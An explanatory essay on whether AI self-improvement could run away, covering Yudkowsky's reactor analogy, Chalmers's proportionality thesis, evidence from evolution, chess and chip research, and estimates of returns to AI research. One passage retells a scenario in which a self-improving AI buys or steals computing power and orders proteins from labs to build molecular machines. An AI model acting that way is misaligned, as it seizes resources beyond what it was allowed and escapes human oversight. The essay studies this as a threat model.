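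If returns are logarithmic, the world Yudkowsky imagined for this case follows: millions of copies of von Neumann would accomplish only slightly more than one, and hardly anybody would pay to run them. The argument is weakest where it infers low returns from the difficulty of problems. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how hard a basic logic problem is, with a machine-checked proof. That result is a warning against trusting the inference too far.

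The middle case, "intelligence combustion", has *k* slightly above 1. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades as people keep reinvesting what they discover and earn. On this view, AIs join that process without changing its character. One AI is insignificant compared with more than seven billion people, so most of its improvements come from the rest of the economy. Growth speeds up gradually as AI labour gets cheaper. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this position to Hanson, and thought it would leave people some chance to react.

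The third case is the "intelligence explosion", with *k* well above 1 and fast reinvestment. People have made all their discoveries with much the same brains, because they could not use the gains from agriculture or science to speed up their neurons. An AI could use its gains to make itself think faster. In Yudkowsky's scenario, it rewrites its software, buys or steals computing power, works out how proteins fold, and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that will make the proteins, some within 72 hours. It uses the proteins to build molecular machines and then far better computers. AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, but it is a specialised program that does no AI research, so its success is little evidence for or against the rest of the scenario.

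He warned that the three cases are points on a spectrum that combines several independent factors. The most important are the size of the return and the speed of reinvestment. An AI could have a *k* of 2 and still need three years per round because every improvement requires a new chip factory. A low *k* does not guarantee safety either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical paper that the research group Forethought published in August 2026, points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it further, it would still bring a decade of progress every year.

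### Why an hour can beat a year

Suppose an AI can choose between an investment that makes it 100 times as capable after a year and one that makes it 0.1 per cent more capable after an hour. If it can repeat the second investment every hour, the gains compound, making it 100 times as capable after 192 days and roughly 6,300 times as capable after a year. If each 0.1 per cent gain took a day instead of an hour, it would be only 44 per cent more capable after a year.

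Yudkowsky made this comparison in a footnote, and it explains why he expected an AI to start by rewriting code, which takes the least time. It would then acquire existing computers, which is slower but still quick. Building chip factories takes years, and he thought an AI would try it only if it had exhausted every faster option. In the reactor's terms, an AI that depends on new factories is waiting for delayed neutrons, while one that can grow on code and existing machines is "prompt critical". The hardware overhang therefore matters to his argument even though he expected better algorithms to contribute more than extra hardware.

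Besides running more copies, extra machines make every later software improvement more valuable. Similarly, a $1 million innovation that makes all of a company's processes 1 per cent better is a terrible purchase for a $10 million company but an excellent one for a $1 billion company. Yudkowsky therefore thought that adding enough computers could push *k* from below 1 to above it, as adding bricks did in Chicago. He worried that a well-funded group might get good early results from a self-improving design and then run it on 100,000 times as much computing power. He saw almost no way to estimate how likely this was.

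He also thought the AI might gain least from adding more minds of the same kind, more from making minds bigger or faster, and most from designing better ones. He argued that no number of chimpanzees can do a human researcher's work, and like Sandberg, he doubted that extra workers can make up for a lack of time. If he was right, the number of copies that fit on a company's computers measures only the least productive use of those computers.

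Compounding alone does not determine how far the leader gets ahead. In the hourly example, where capability grows at 0.1 per cent an hour, a leader one week ahead is only 18 per cent more capable than a rival on the same path. For the seven-day lead to be worth a factor of 100, capability would have to double about every 25 hours. When Yudkowsky announced the paper online, a reader objected that if investment worked like a chain reaction, the investor with the highest rate of return would already dominate the Earth. The answer in the thread was that humans arguably have done so, and that poorer countries such as China can grow faster than rich ones by importing what others already know.

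### Can the rounds keep getting shorter?

In an older calculation, progress accelerates only because each round takes less time. It assumes that computing speeds double every 18 months while humans do the research, and that the researchers then start running on the computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months, the one after that four and a half, and speeds reach infinity after 36 months. Yudkowsky did not believe the numbers, but he took them as a hint that research should go much faster once researchers can speed themselves up.

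The 2013 blog post *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* objected that chip engineers never worked with unaided brains. Their education, computers and software improved as chips did, so the 18-month trend already includes a good deal of feedback. A model that switches cleanly from unchanging human researchers to self-improving machines is therefore too crude. The original argument still partly holds, because the engineers' neurons did not get faster, and AI would remove that limit.

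*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* analyzes what runaway growth requires, calling the time each round takes the *generation time*. If every round takes at least some fixed minimum time, only a finite number fit before any given date, so capability on that date is finite however large the gain from each round. If the rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, then 1/4 and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and capability grows without limit in that time even if each round adds only the same small amount. Rounds of 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly for this, because their total time has no limit.

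The result shows which quantity to watch, even though no real process reaches infinity. The rounds in AI development range from decades for a new generation of chip-making machines, through months for training a new model, to seconds for changing the software that gives a model its tools. According to the paper, the shortest rounds should run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same, because each affects only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. This is a serious problem for growth of 0.1 per cent an hour, which would require 8,760 successive improvements to last a year. If code changes alone could yield a tenfold gain in total, an AI improving at that rate would exhaust them in 96 days and then have to rely on slower kinds of improvement.

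According to the paper, growth could plausibly accelerate while AI takes over from human researchers and the rounds get shorter, then continue at a steady, very fast exponential rate, and finally level off. Yudkowsky also expected code changes to hit a ceiling at some point. He thought the AI would be clever enough by then to find another way to improve, and his scenario depends heavily on this belief.

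### Bottleneck or breakthrough

Yudkowsky therefore predicted that any self-improving AI that gets no outside help will either get stuck early, because it is not clever enough to find improvements that matter, or break through into rapid growth. He called this "bottleneck or breakthrough". Some AIs would lie on the border and make slow, steady progress, but he thought the border could be narrow and that these AIs would be moving towards rapid growth. In 2013 he noted that all existing AIs had got stuck.

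The border is narrow only if improvements do not lower *k*. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, *k* can start above 1 and fall below it. Suppose the first gain is 1 unit and *k* starts at 1.2, then falls by 0.05 every round. The gains grow for four rounds, which would look like the beginning of an explosion, then hold steady for one round and shrink after that. They total about 15 units.

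Since 2013, AI development has also taken a route that the prediction leaves out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recounts how AI has helped to find better training methods and faster ways of multiplying matrices, and how it writes code for new AI systems. It does this alongside human researchers. In the reactor model, they are like the uranium's spontaneous neutrons, because they provide a steady outside supply of improvements for the AI to multiply. With a *k* of 0.5, the AI doubles what they achieve, and with a *k* of 0.9 it multiplies it by ten. If *k* rises gradually, people should see research speed up a great deal before the process can sustain itself. They would get little warning if *k* jumped from 0.5 to above 1 in one step, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind when he wrote of a basic breakthrough.

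### How capable the AI has to be

Since Good had assumed more than he needed, Yudkowsky tried to set upper and lower bounds on the minimum ability a machine would need to start an intelligence explosion. An optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster, falls short. Running it on itself produces a faster compiler, but one that makes the same changes as the old one, so a second pass gains nothing. Programs that imitate evolution have not set off an explosion either. Natural selection did produce humans without any foresight, but it needed a vast number of attempts, by one estimate between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms.

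He put an AI with von Neumann's ability, running very fast and in many copies, at the top of the range. He reasoned that if such an AI could not design something better than itself, humans couldn't either. His median guess was somewhere in the middle, well below that level, and he said it rested mostly on ignorance.

An AI partway between natural selection and a human expert might be worse at programming than the expert but try many more ideas. It might also search more cleverly than natural selection while trying far fewer designs. It could use each improvement in its next search, whereas evolution never used the intelligence of early humans to plan the next mutation. Yudkowsky also took seriously the possibility that a mind well below the human level would do no better than chance at redesigning itself. Human researchers would then have to do all the work until the AI was competent at computer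 science.

He regarded each new combination of cleverness and computing power as a test, and every test so far had come out negative. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple formula for estimating the chance of something that has not yet happened. After 100 negative tests, it gives about a 1 per cent chance that the next is positive, but about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the next 100 is. These figures come almost entirely from the formula's assumption that, before any tests, every value of the underlying probability was equally likely, so they mainly illustrate why many past failures give little reassurance about a long series of future tests.

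A careful project would need a more capable AI before it could begin self-improvement. Yudkowsky expected such a project to require proof that each change to the AI would preserve its goals. This requires an AI that already understands its own design well, and it makes each round of improvement take longer. A less cautious competitor could start sooner and improve its AI faster.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

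Philosophers mostly met the argument in a different form, as a chain of machines described in Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010). Humans build the first AI more intelligent than themselves. It builds a successor that is more intelligent by at least the same amount, the successor does the same, and after enough steps the result is far beyond human level. The argument depends on what Chalmers called the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

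If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations produce a 100-fold increase. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, the total increase is only about 21 per cent, even over infinitely many generations. Chalmers gave this halving pattern as an example of how the thesis might fail, and judged diminishing returns to be perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. For his argument to work, the thesis only has to hold for some type of AI, over enough generations to get far beyond humans.

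His main reason for believing it was that small differences in ability can make large differences to what people design. Turing was not so different from the average person, yet he designed a computer and the average person does not. But Turing's design did not produce a more capable Turing, so the example shows only one large return on ability and leaves open whether the next generation would get another.

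The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever-smaller increases converges to a limit. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to 26 commentaries, that he had defined each step to be at least as big as the first. This answers the formal objection, but whether such steps exist still depends on the thesis. Chalmers called the thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

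Chalmers also repeated a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. A superb teacher could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, so there should be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers suggested that the limits of human brains would cause diminishing returns, and that AI design might be different. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone cannot make an explosion likely.

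The philosopher David Thorstad later argued against the thesis using the history of computer hardware. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis* reports his argument that if intelligence had kept pace with the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent since 1972. This counts strongly against proportional returns to hardware, but bears less directly on Chalmers's claim about what a more intelligent designer can achieve.

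The thesis also doesn't specify how long each generation takes. At one generation a day, 49 generations take seven weeks, and at one every three months they take about 12 years. Chalmers expected the later steps to go quickly because the AIs would run on fast hardware, but he claimed only "within decades". His argument could be entirely correct even if a week's head start gave no useful advantage.

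### A number without a unit

Intelligence, unlike neutrons, can't be counted in an agreed unit, and the value of *k* depends on the unit. If an AI's score grows by 10 per cent a round, from 1 to 1.1 to 1.21 to 1.331, the gains are 0.1, 0.11 and 0.121. Each gain is 1.1 times the one before, so *k* is 1.1, which is above the critical value. If the same AI is measured by the logarithm of its score, every gain is the same size, so *k* is exactly 1, the critical value.

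Chess ratings are a logarithm of playing strength, so a program whose rating rises steadily is improving linearly by its rating and exponentially by its odds of beating a fixed opponent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that some conclusions hold on both scales. For example, if a score grows without limit by some date, so does its logarithm. This isn't true of every pair of measures. When an AI stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, the average time between its mistakes goes to infinity, but its accuracy only reaches 100 per cent.

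Chalmers knew that his thesis would fail on some rescaled measures of intelligence, and needed it to hold only for one that matches ordinary ideas of intelligence. He also offered an approach that avoids the notion of intelligence. It starts with an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, where better programmers can write AIs that program better still, and then asks separately which other abilities rise with it. This approach is more useful for judging a race between projects, because an AI could become superb at writing AI software without becoming equally good at strategy or persuasion, and the leading project would need some such ability to stop its rivals.

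Yudkowsky deliberately defined intelligence loosely, comparing the situation to early scientists who could point at fire and ask why it was hot before they had a theory of it. This is a reasonable way to pose a question, but it does not produce a value for *k*, and he did not claim to have one. He presented the size of the returns as an open problem, including whether an AI reaching human level would still be improving quickly or would already have used up its easy gains.

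He asked other researchers to replace verbal positions with return curves, which are formulas for how much improvement a given investment produces. Each side would first write down its own curves and say which past observations would rule them out. Researchers would then put the rival curves into a common model to show which assumptions lead to which outcomes. The last and hardest step would be to weigh all the possibilities against history and calculate how likely an intelligence explosion is. He thought the project would take at least a doctoral thesis.

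Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data to examine whether the feedback from self-improvement can outrun diminishing returns. Such measurements cannot settle the question, because whether growth runs away depends on the whole curve of returns, including the parts no AI has reached. High returns today are therefore evidence for an explosion but not proof, and low returns today do not rule one out.

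Yudkowsky expected the first formal models to be inconclusive. But he was confident that *k* would be well above 1, because he believed that the evolution of human intelligence had ruled out most of the curves on which self-improvement dies out.

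## What evolution, chess and the history of science were taken to show

Yudkowsky listed a dozen observations that might bear on the returns to reinvestment, from chess programs to the printing press. In some, exponentially growing effort brings only steady gains, while in others modest effort brings large ones. He warned readers not to pick the case they liked best and call it the natural precedent for AI. All the observations are true, so a good theory has to fit them all.

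### Five million years of brain growth

By Yudkowsky's dates, evolution took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to reach modern humans. If every improvement to the brain took ten times as much evolution as the one before, the second step should have been far longer than the first, but it was shorter. Brains also grew only about fourfold over the whole period. He concluded that large gains in intelligence do not require exponentially more search or hardware.

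Three named fossils are not enough to measure how much cleverer each species was than the last. Yudkowsky pointed to tools, campfires, throats shaped for speech and skull sizes, which seemed to him to follow a straight line or one that curves gently upwards, though he admitted that this was hard to quantify.

Elapsed time is also a poor measure of how much selection took place. As early humans came to rely more on intelligence, it probably had a greater influence on who survived and had children. A million years late in human evolution could then contain far more selection for intelligence than a million years early on, so steady progress could hide falling returns. Yudkowsky answered with a standard result from population genetics. If a mutation raises its carriers' reproductive success by a fraction *s*, it has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and takes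 about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so in a population of *N*. For an advantage of 3 per cent in a population of 500,000, that means a 6 per cent chance and 875 generations. If later mutations had brought only a tenth of that advantage, they would have had a 0.6 per cent chance and needed 8,750 generations, and the evolution of intelligence would have slowed sharply.

The formula limits how far the reproductive benefit of each mutation can have fallen, but each mutation's contribution to thinking ability could have fallen further. If people preferred even slightly cleverer mates, a tiny improvement could have led to many extra children. Yudkowsky conceded this, and noted that an AI working on a scientific problem gets no such disproportionate benefit from being slightly better.

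He also argued from energy. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, some of which could go to the immune system instead. Suppose a mutation improves the brain's algorithms so that the same thinking takes only 19 per cent. If extra thinking is worth little, the brain should shrink, just as a household with enough light spends less on lighting after buying efficient bulbs. But brains grew, which suggests that better algorithms made additional brain tissue useful enough to justify the extra energy. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox, in which people may use so much more lighting when it becomes cheaper that they spend more in total. For an AI, better software would likewise make it worth acquiring more computers.

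The growth has other possible explanations. Richer food could have supplied the energy for a large brain even if its algorithms had not improved. If the main benefit of a big brain was outwitting other people, brains could have kept growing in an arms race even as each enlargement added less ability. The growth also did not continue indefinitely, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. Yudkowsky drew only a qualitative conclusion from the energy argument, and said it showed very little about how much a larger brain gains if its algorithms stay the same.

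If the record does show steady returns, with each unit of selection adding about the same amount of ability, then ability rises in a straight line under steady natural selection, because the selection comes from outside and does not grow with the ability it produces. An AI that redesigns itself puts in more effort as it becomes more able. If its effort is proportional to its ability, its ability grows exponentially, but the fossil record cannot show whether the rate would be 1 per cent a day or 1 per cent a year. The percentage would rise only if returns increased, and Yudkowsky thought stronger selection could explain the upward bend in the record without increasing returns.

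He expected AI designers to do better than evolution because natural selection needs every intermediate form to be useful. It has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, for example, which an engineer can imagine directly. He inferred that no stage on the way to human-level intelligence should be harder for engineers than it was for evolution, though the relative difficulty of the stages could differ. He said he would be astonished if engineers needed 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach the human level. But he accepted that chess programs beat people by methods that do not carry over to anything else. Today's language models learned from human writing and passed through no stage resembling *Homo erectus*, so the sequence of human evolution is a poor guide to which of their next improvements will be hard.

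The evolutionary record is also subject to a selection effect, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study it. Yudkowsky compared this to lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks, when every lock takes ten hours or more on average. The lucky few who finish will have spent roughly as long on the hard locks as on the very hard ones. Similarly, the time evolution took to complete a step may not show how difficult the step was. But difficult steps should be spread across the whole history of life, and he argued, drawing on work by Shulman and Bostrom, that the few million years since *Australopithecus* are too short to contain one.

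Yudkowsky reasoned that if improvements had become steadily harder, other species should have had time to catch up while humans were slowly developing full language. By comparison, many species are poisonous, and none has got far enough ahead of the rest to take over the world's poison niches. But chimpanzees were not trying to develop language, and their way of life may not have rewarded it. They also could not copy human genes, whereas an AI company can often copy its rival's methods.

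### Gains that come only once

Landing on the Moon took the combined work of many people. Humans greatly outnumber chimpanzees and pass on what they learn through speech and writing, which may explain more of the gap between the two species' achievements than better brains do. Learning to accumulate knowledge may also be something a species does only once, in which case we should not expect an AI to gain as much over humans as humans gained over chimpanzees.

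Yudkowsky argued both sides of this. Humans might be only slightly past the threshold, since their communication is still very inefficient. Nobody can copy a skill from one head to another or produce a thousand Einsteins who share their thoughts. But getting slightly past the threshold might have brought most of the benefit. A thousand people who pass on a little of what they learn could outdo a hundred million who pass on nothing, while a thousand perfect communicators might lose to a hundred million imperfect ones. On the other hand, the printing press came long after speech and writing and still seems to have had a larger effect than either.

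Another candidate for a one-time gain is the ability to think about anything. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* contains a fictional theorem that any mind at the human level can think every thinkable thought. Yudkowsky found this less convincing, because many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. Someone with endless patience could simulate von Neumann's brain by following rules with pencil and paper and still not understand the mathematics.

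His general reply was that nobody can invent the steam engine twice, but people have kept finding new things to invent. He thought it very unlikely that such a young species had already crossed every important threshold, particularly since humans cannot rewrite their own brains or expand onto new hardware. He accepted that growth records can hardly confirm or refute such a threshold. His reply makes further large gains plausible but gives no reason to think that an AI would reach them quickly. Some of those gains are open to every project, since any developer can train models on accumulated human writing and copy its own best model.

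### Chess and Deep Blue's missing chips

In chess's Elo rating system, a gap of 200 points means that the stronger player should take about 76 per cent of the points, whether the players are beginners or champions. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, reported an estimate that a program needs about six times as much computing to look one level further ahead. In experiments from the 1970s, each extra level added about 200 points, but less once a program was rated above 2,000. At 200 points a level, a program would need 36 times the computing to gain 400 points and 216 times to gain 600. People who expect self-improvement to fizzle out have this pattern in mind.

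Yudkowsky compared this with the gains from better programs. He put Deep Blue's rating at around 2,700, running at 11.8 billion floating-point operations (basic calculations with decimal numbers) a second. Deep Rybka 3, a leading program about a decade later, had a rating of 3,202 on an ordinary Intel processor, which he said ran at 2.4 billion. The newer program was therefore 500 points stronger with about a fifth of the computing power.

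Yudkowsky's figure for Deep Blue leaves out most of the machine's computing power. The reference article *Deep Blue (chess computer)* says it scored 11.38 billion operations a second on LINPACK, a standard test for supercomputers, and he probably meant this number. LINPACK measures the 30 general-purpose processors, but Deep Blue also had 480 chips built only for chess. Hsu, who designed them, wrote in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that they provided most of its computing power. The system examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions for each. The total is up to about 8 trillion instructions a second, nearly 700 times Yudkowsky's figure.

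The number for Rybka's machine is also too low, since 2.4 billion matches the clock speed of a processor that had four cores. If each core carried out four instructions per clock cycle, the total was about 38 billion a second. Deep Blue would then have had about 200 times as much computing power as Rybka. Yudkowsky put the ratio at only five, so his figures made his case look weaker than it was.

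The factor of 200 is rough, because a programmer would not make an ordinary computer imitate the chess chips step by step. The ratings are not strictly comparable either, partly because Deep Blue's is estimated from few games. Grace also found that Rybka entered the Swedish rating list at the same time as a faster computer. The new computer raised the average program by 120 points, but subtracting those still leaves Rybka at about 3,080. Tests of the modern program Stockfish on slow hardware avoid most of these problems. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that Stockfish 8, limited to the power of a 1997 personal computer, still played at about 3,000.

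Better software clearly improved computer chess as much as an enormous amount of extra hardware would have, and it came from enthusiasts whose combined effort was small compared with Intel's. But people found these improvements, and a chess program cannot use its skill at chess to write a better one, so even very high returns to programming in this field do not demonstrate a feedback loop.

### Algorithms in six fields

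Grace, then a visiting fellow at MIRI, wanted to know whether chess was typical. She gathered competition results, rating lists and published benchmarks from six fields, and estimated the contribution of software by subtracting what better hardware would have produced. She trusted competitions more than retrospective surveys, because people who write about progress tend to choose the algorithms that improved most. Grace found that:

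- Programs for Boolean satisfiability, which look for true-or-false values that make a logical formula come out true, became 5 to 15 per cent faster a year in competitions. Problems that had taken longest generally improved most.
- Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and Go programs about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year. Hardware accounted for roughly half the gain in both games.
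- The largest number that anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades in which computing power rose 10,000-fold.
- Physics simulations owed about half their improvement to hardware.
- Some programs for mixed integer programming, a kind of planning problem, doubled in speed every year on fixed hardware. Grace warned that this field attracted attention because it had improved so much.
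- Machine learning made steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy, though some vision tasks had recently sped up.

Overall, better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Progress came in small steps and was fairly smooth over periods of several years. This is mild evidence against the idea that one project will leap ahead by finding a single insight.

Grace also quoted an exception that matters more in hindsight. In a 2012 image-recognition contest, Geoffrey Hinton's team got 15 per cent of its answers wrong, while everybody else got about 25 per cent wrong. The computer scientist Yann LeCun attributed the success to an old method that the team had made very efficient on graphics chips, which let them train a model in about a week and try many variations. Hardware had made an existing idea far more valuable, and that idea led to much of today's AI. AI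 Impacts later noted that Grace's figures stop in 2013 and that machine learning has since moved faster.

Later researchers studied more cases. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) examined chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and attributed half or more of all improvement to computing power, including the changes in algorithms needed to use it. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2022), Thompson and Sherry objected that bold claims about algorithms often rested on inadequate data or narrow problems, so they surveyed 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers. Yudkowsky's belief that software had mattered more than hardware throughout AI fits some of these fields much better than others.

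### More chips, more papers

Intel spent exponentially more money and researchers' time on each generation of processors, and the number of transistors on a chip also grew exponentially, but Yudkowsky stressed that the chips improved faster than the spending rose. For example, if spending doubles every four years and the transistor count every two, twice the spending goes with four times the transistors. Engineers with ordinary human brains had sustained this progress for decades, so he thought faster engineers should produce faster progress.

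The argument is weak because it measures success in transistors. Each doubling of computing power adds a fixed number of rating points to a chess program, so exponential growth in transistors can mean linear growth in what the computer achieves. Hardware progress was also uneven, since individual processors almost stopped getting faster after 2004.

Science as a whole looks much less promising. The number of papers published worldwide doubled about every 27 years, so scientists published nearly three times as many in 2010 as in 1970. Yet Yudkowsky doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He cited the economist Tyler Cowen's figures showing that growth in American total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain, fell from 0.75 per cent a year before the 1970s to 0.25 per cent afterwards.

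Perhaps the remaining problems are harder, or discoveries have to come one after another and extra scientists cannot speed them up. In either case, thousands of AI copies would face the same limits. Yudkowsky preferred to blame bureaucracy, older scientists who never accept new theories, and organisations in which only a handful of members feel they have room to do something important. An AI might have none of these problems. He said that the sociology of science was not his field, and he offered little evidence for choosing these explanations, which suited his thesis.

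One of his examples was a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played against more than 50,000 people on the internet, who voted on their moves with advice from young chess stars. Together they played far better than even the best of them could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky suggested that AIs would have pooled their abilities better by copying skills from one another. He then learned that Kasparov had been reading his opponents' online discussions during the game, and added that this weakened the evidence substantially.

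### Extrapolating a trend or explaining it

Hanson drew different conclusions from history because he favoured what psychologists call the *outside view*. People who picture in detail how they will do their Christmas shopping expect to finish earlier than they do, and they predict better if they recall when they finished last year. Hanson therefore compared advanced AI with earlier jumps in the rate of growth, which he dated to the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From their timing and size, he inferred that another jump would be substantially overdue if it had not come within a century, and that it would leave the economy doubling every week to month.

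Hanson also wanted theories about the far future to be tested on familiar cases first. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, his test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It had lost most of its funding by the early 1970s and dispersed. Yudkowsky thought the feedback had been too weak, because too little of what the team made went back into making its members more capable.

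Yudkowsky took his objection to extrapolating from economics. For years, unemployment in America was low when inflation was high. When the central bank tried to exploit this by allowing more inflation, workers and employers came to expect rising prices, and the relationship changed. The economist Robert Lucas concluded that forecasters should model the causes of people's behaviour, because a pattern in past data may not hold once policy changes. Yudkowsky applied this argument, known as the *Lucas critique*, to Moore's law. Minds running a million times as fast as a human would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he saw no reason to expect them to take another 18 months to develop the next generation of chips.

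Yudkowsky also complained that everyone who took the outside view chose a different comparison. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated Moore's law, Hanson used farming and industry, and one online commenter chose prophecies of a new world, which have never come true. Hanson could reply that invented causes are just as easy to choose and harder to check. Yudkowsky granted that complicated models are hard to fit to so little data.

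The Lucas critique is a good reason to distrust a trend line extended past the arrival of AI researchers, but it doesn't supply a replacement, and it also applies to Yudkowsky's favourite evidence. Better brains did not make mutations arrive faster, and better chess programs did not write their successors. In both cases, something outside the system made the improvements and stayed much the same throughout. Such records are useful against sweeping claims, such as the claim that intelligence always takes exponentially more resources to improve, but they can't establish whether returns stay high when the improver itself keeps changing, because hardly any of them include that. Chip design comes closest, since engineers use computers to design computers, but the engineers' brains stayed the same.

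Most of these records are not enough to plot a return curve, even for an improver whose ability stays fixed, because they show progress but not the effort behind it. Grace could measure how much faster programs became, but seldom how many people had worked on them or for how long. A gain of fifty rating points a year is a much better return on the work of ten programmers than on the work of ten thousand. Economists who study whether ideas are getting harder to find have since tried to measure the effort as well.

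## Measuring the returns to AI research

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a growth model that connects research effort to the progress it produces. He wrote it to explain how an economy's growth could stay roughly constant while the number of researchers multiplied. People who study AI have since applied the model to software, replacing Yudkowsky's *k* with *r*, the *returns to research effort*, which they could estimate from data. The value of *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

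Unlike *k*, *r* has a usable unit. Software counts as twice as efficient if it lets the same computers do twice as much AI research, for instance by running twice as many equally good AI researchers.

### The growth equation

Call software efficiency *A* and research effort *R*. The equation for how fast *A* rises is

speed of progress = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

where δ (delta) only sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) is 1 or less and allows for duplicated work. With a λ of 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. With a λ of 0.6, they make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them try the same ideas.

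The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas becoming harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Each discovery can be made only once, so the next gain takes more work.

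Three steps lead from this equation to *r*:

1. Divide both sides by *A* to get the percentage growth rate, δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β). If effort stays constant, growth slows down as *A* rises.
2. Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient supplies twice as much research effort, so *R* is proportional to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ − β).
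3. Each doubling of *A* therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if *r* = λ/β is above 1.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so that *r* is 1.2. When efficiency doubles, the extra AI researchers make progress 1.52 times as fast, but harder problems slow it by a factor of 1.41, so the growth rate rises by 7 per cent. If β is 0.8 instead, *r* is 0.75 and the growth rate falls by 13 per cent.

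### Below, at and above 1

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrated the possibilities in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* with imaginary AIs that write research papers. At first the computers can run one AI, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same computers to run two AIs. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two AIs need three months to write the next six papers, and the four AIs after them need four and a half months to write the next 18. Each doubling takes longer than the one before, so progress keeps slowing, and *r* is about 0.63.

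If each doubling requires only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. Infinitely many of them fit into eight months, and *r* is about 1.7. If each doubling requires exactly twice as many papers as the last, every doubling takes two months and *r* is 1. Ideas get harder to find in all these cases, but that prevents an explosion only if returns diminish fast enough.

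An *r* below 1 could still bring a turbulent year. Eth and Davidson supposed that software efficiency takes one month to double when AI first takes over all the research. With an *r* of 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They thought this might be similar to the current yearly improvement from software and hardware together, but it would start from AI that could already do all AI research. With an *r* of 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the equation reaches infinity in less than three months. Real software can't improve infinitely, because there must be some limit to what a fixed set of computers can do. At that limit *r* is zero, so an *r* that starts above 1 must eventually fall below 1.

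Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does all the research. If software efficiency has grown at a steady percentage rate while human effort also grew, the extra effort must have just made up for the problems getting harder. In that case, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every eight months and effort doubles every year, *r* is 1.5.

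### Chips that needed 18 times as many researchers

The best-known evidence for low returns is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If research speed is proportional to the number of researchers, the chip industry with its early-1970s staff would have needed about 36 years for a doubling that took two. Research productivity also fell in other fields, including agriculture and drug development.

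Thorstad used this kind of evidence to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He pointed out that the chip industry's progress stayed steady only because effort kept rising. This argument is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a fixed team of AIs would keep making discoveries at the same rate.

But the team would not be fixed in a software intelligence explosion, because every gain in efficiency would add to the research effort. We therefore need to know whether that effort would rise fast enough. By this test, the chip industry had an *r* far above 1, even though its research productivity collapsed. The number of researchers grew 18-fold over four decades, which is about four doublings of effort, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, giving an *r* of about 5. Davidson had earlier estimated about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5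 for the graphics chips used in AI, though Eth and Davidson warned that these estimates might be somewhat too high.

An *r* of 5 for chips does not mean that chips could have set off an explosion by themselves, because a chip with twice as many transistors does not do twice as much chip research. In the economy as a whole, research effort has grown faster than income per person, so *r* is below 1. If AI software is more like the economy than like chips, Thorstad's pessimism would be right.

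Chan and colleagues calculated that once AI does all the research, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would expand the automated workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much. Because of this difference, they take the possibility seriously despite the evidence from other fields.

### Estimates that start from image recognition

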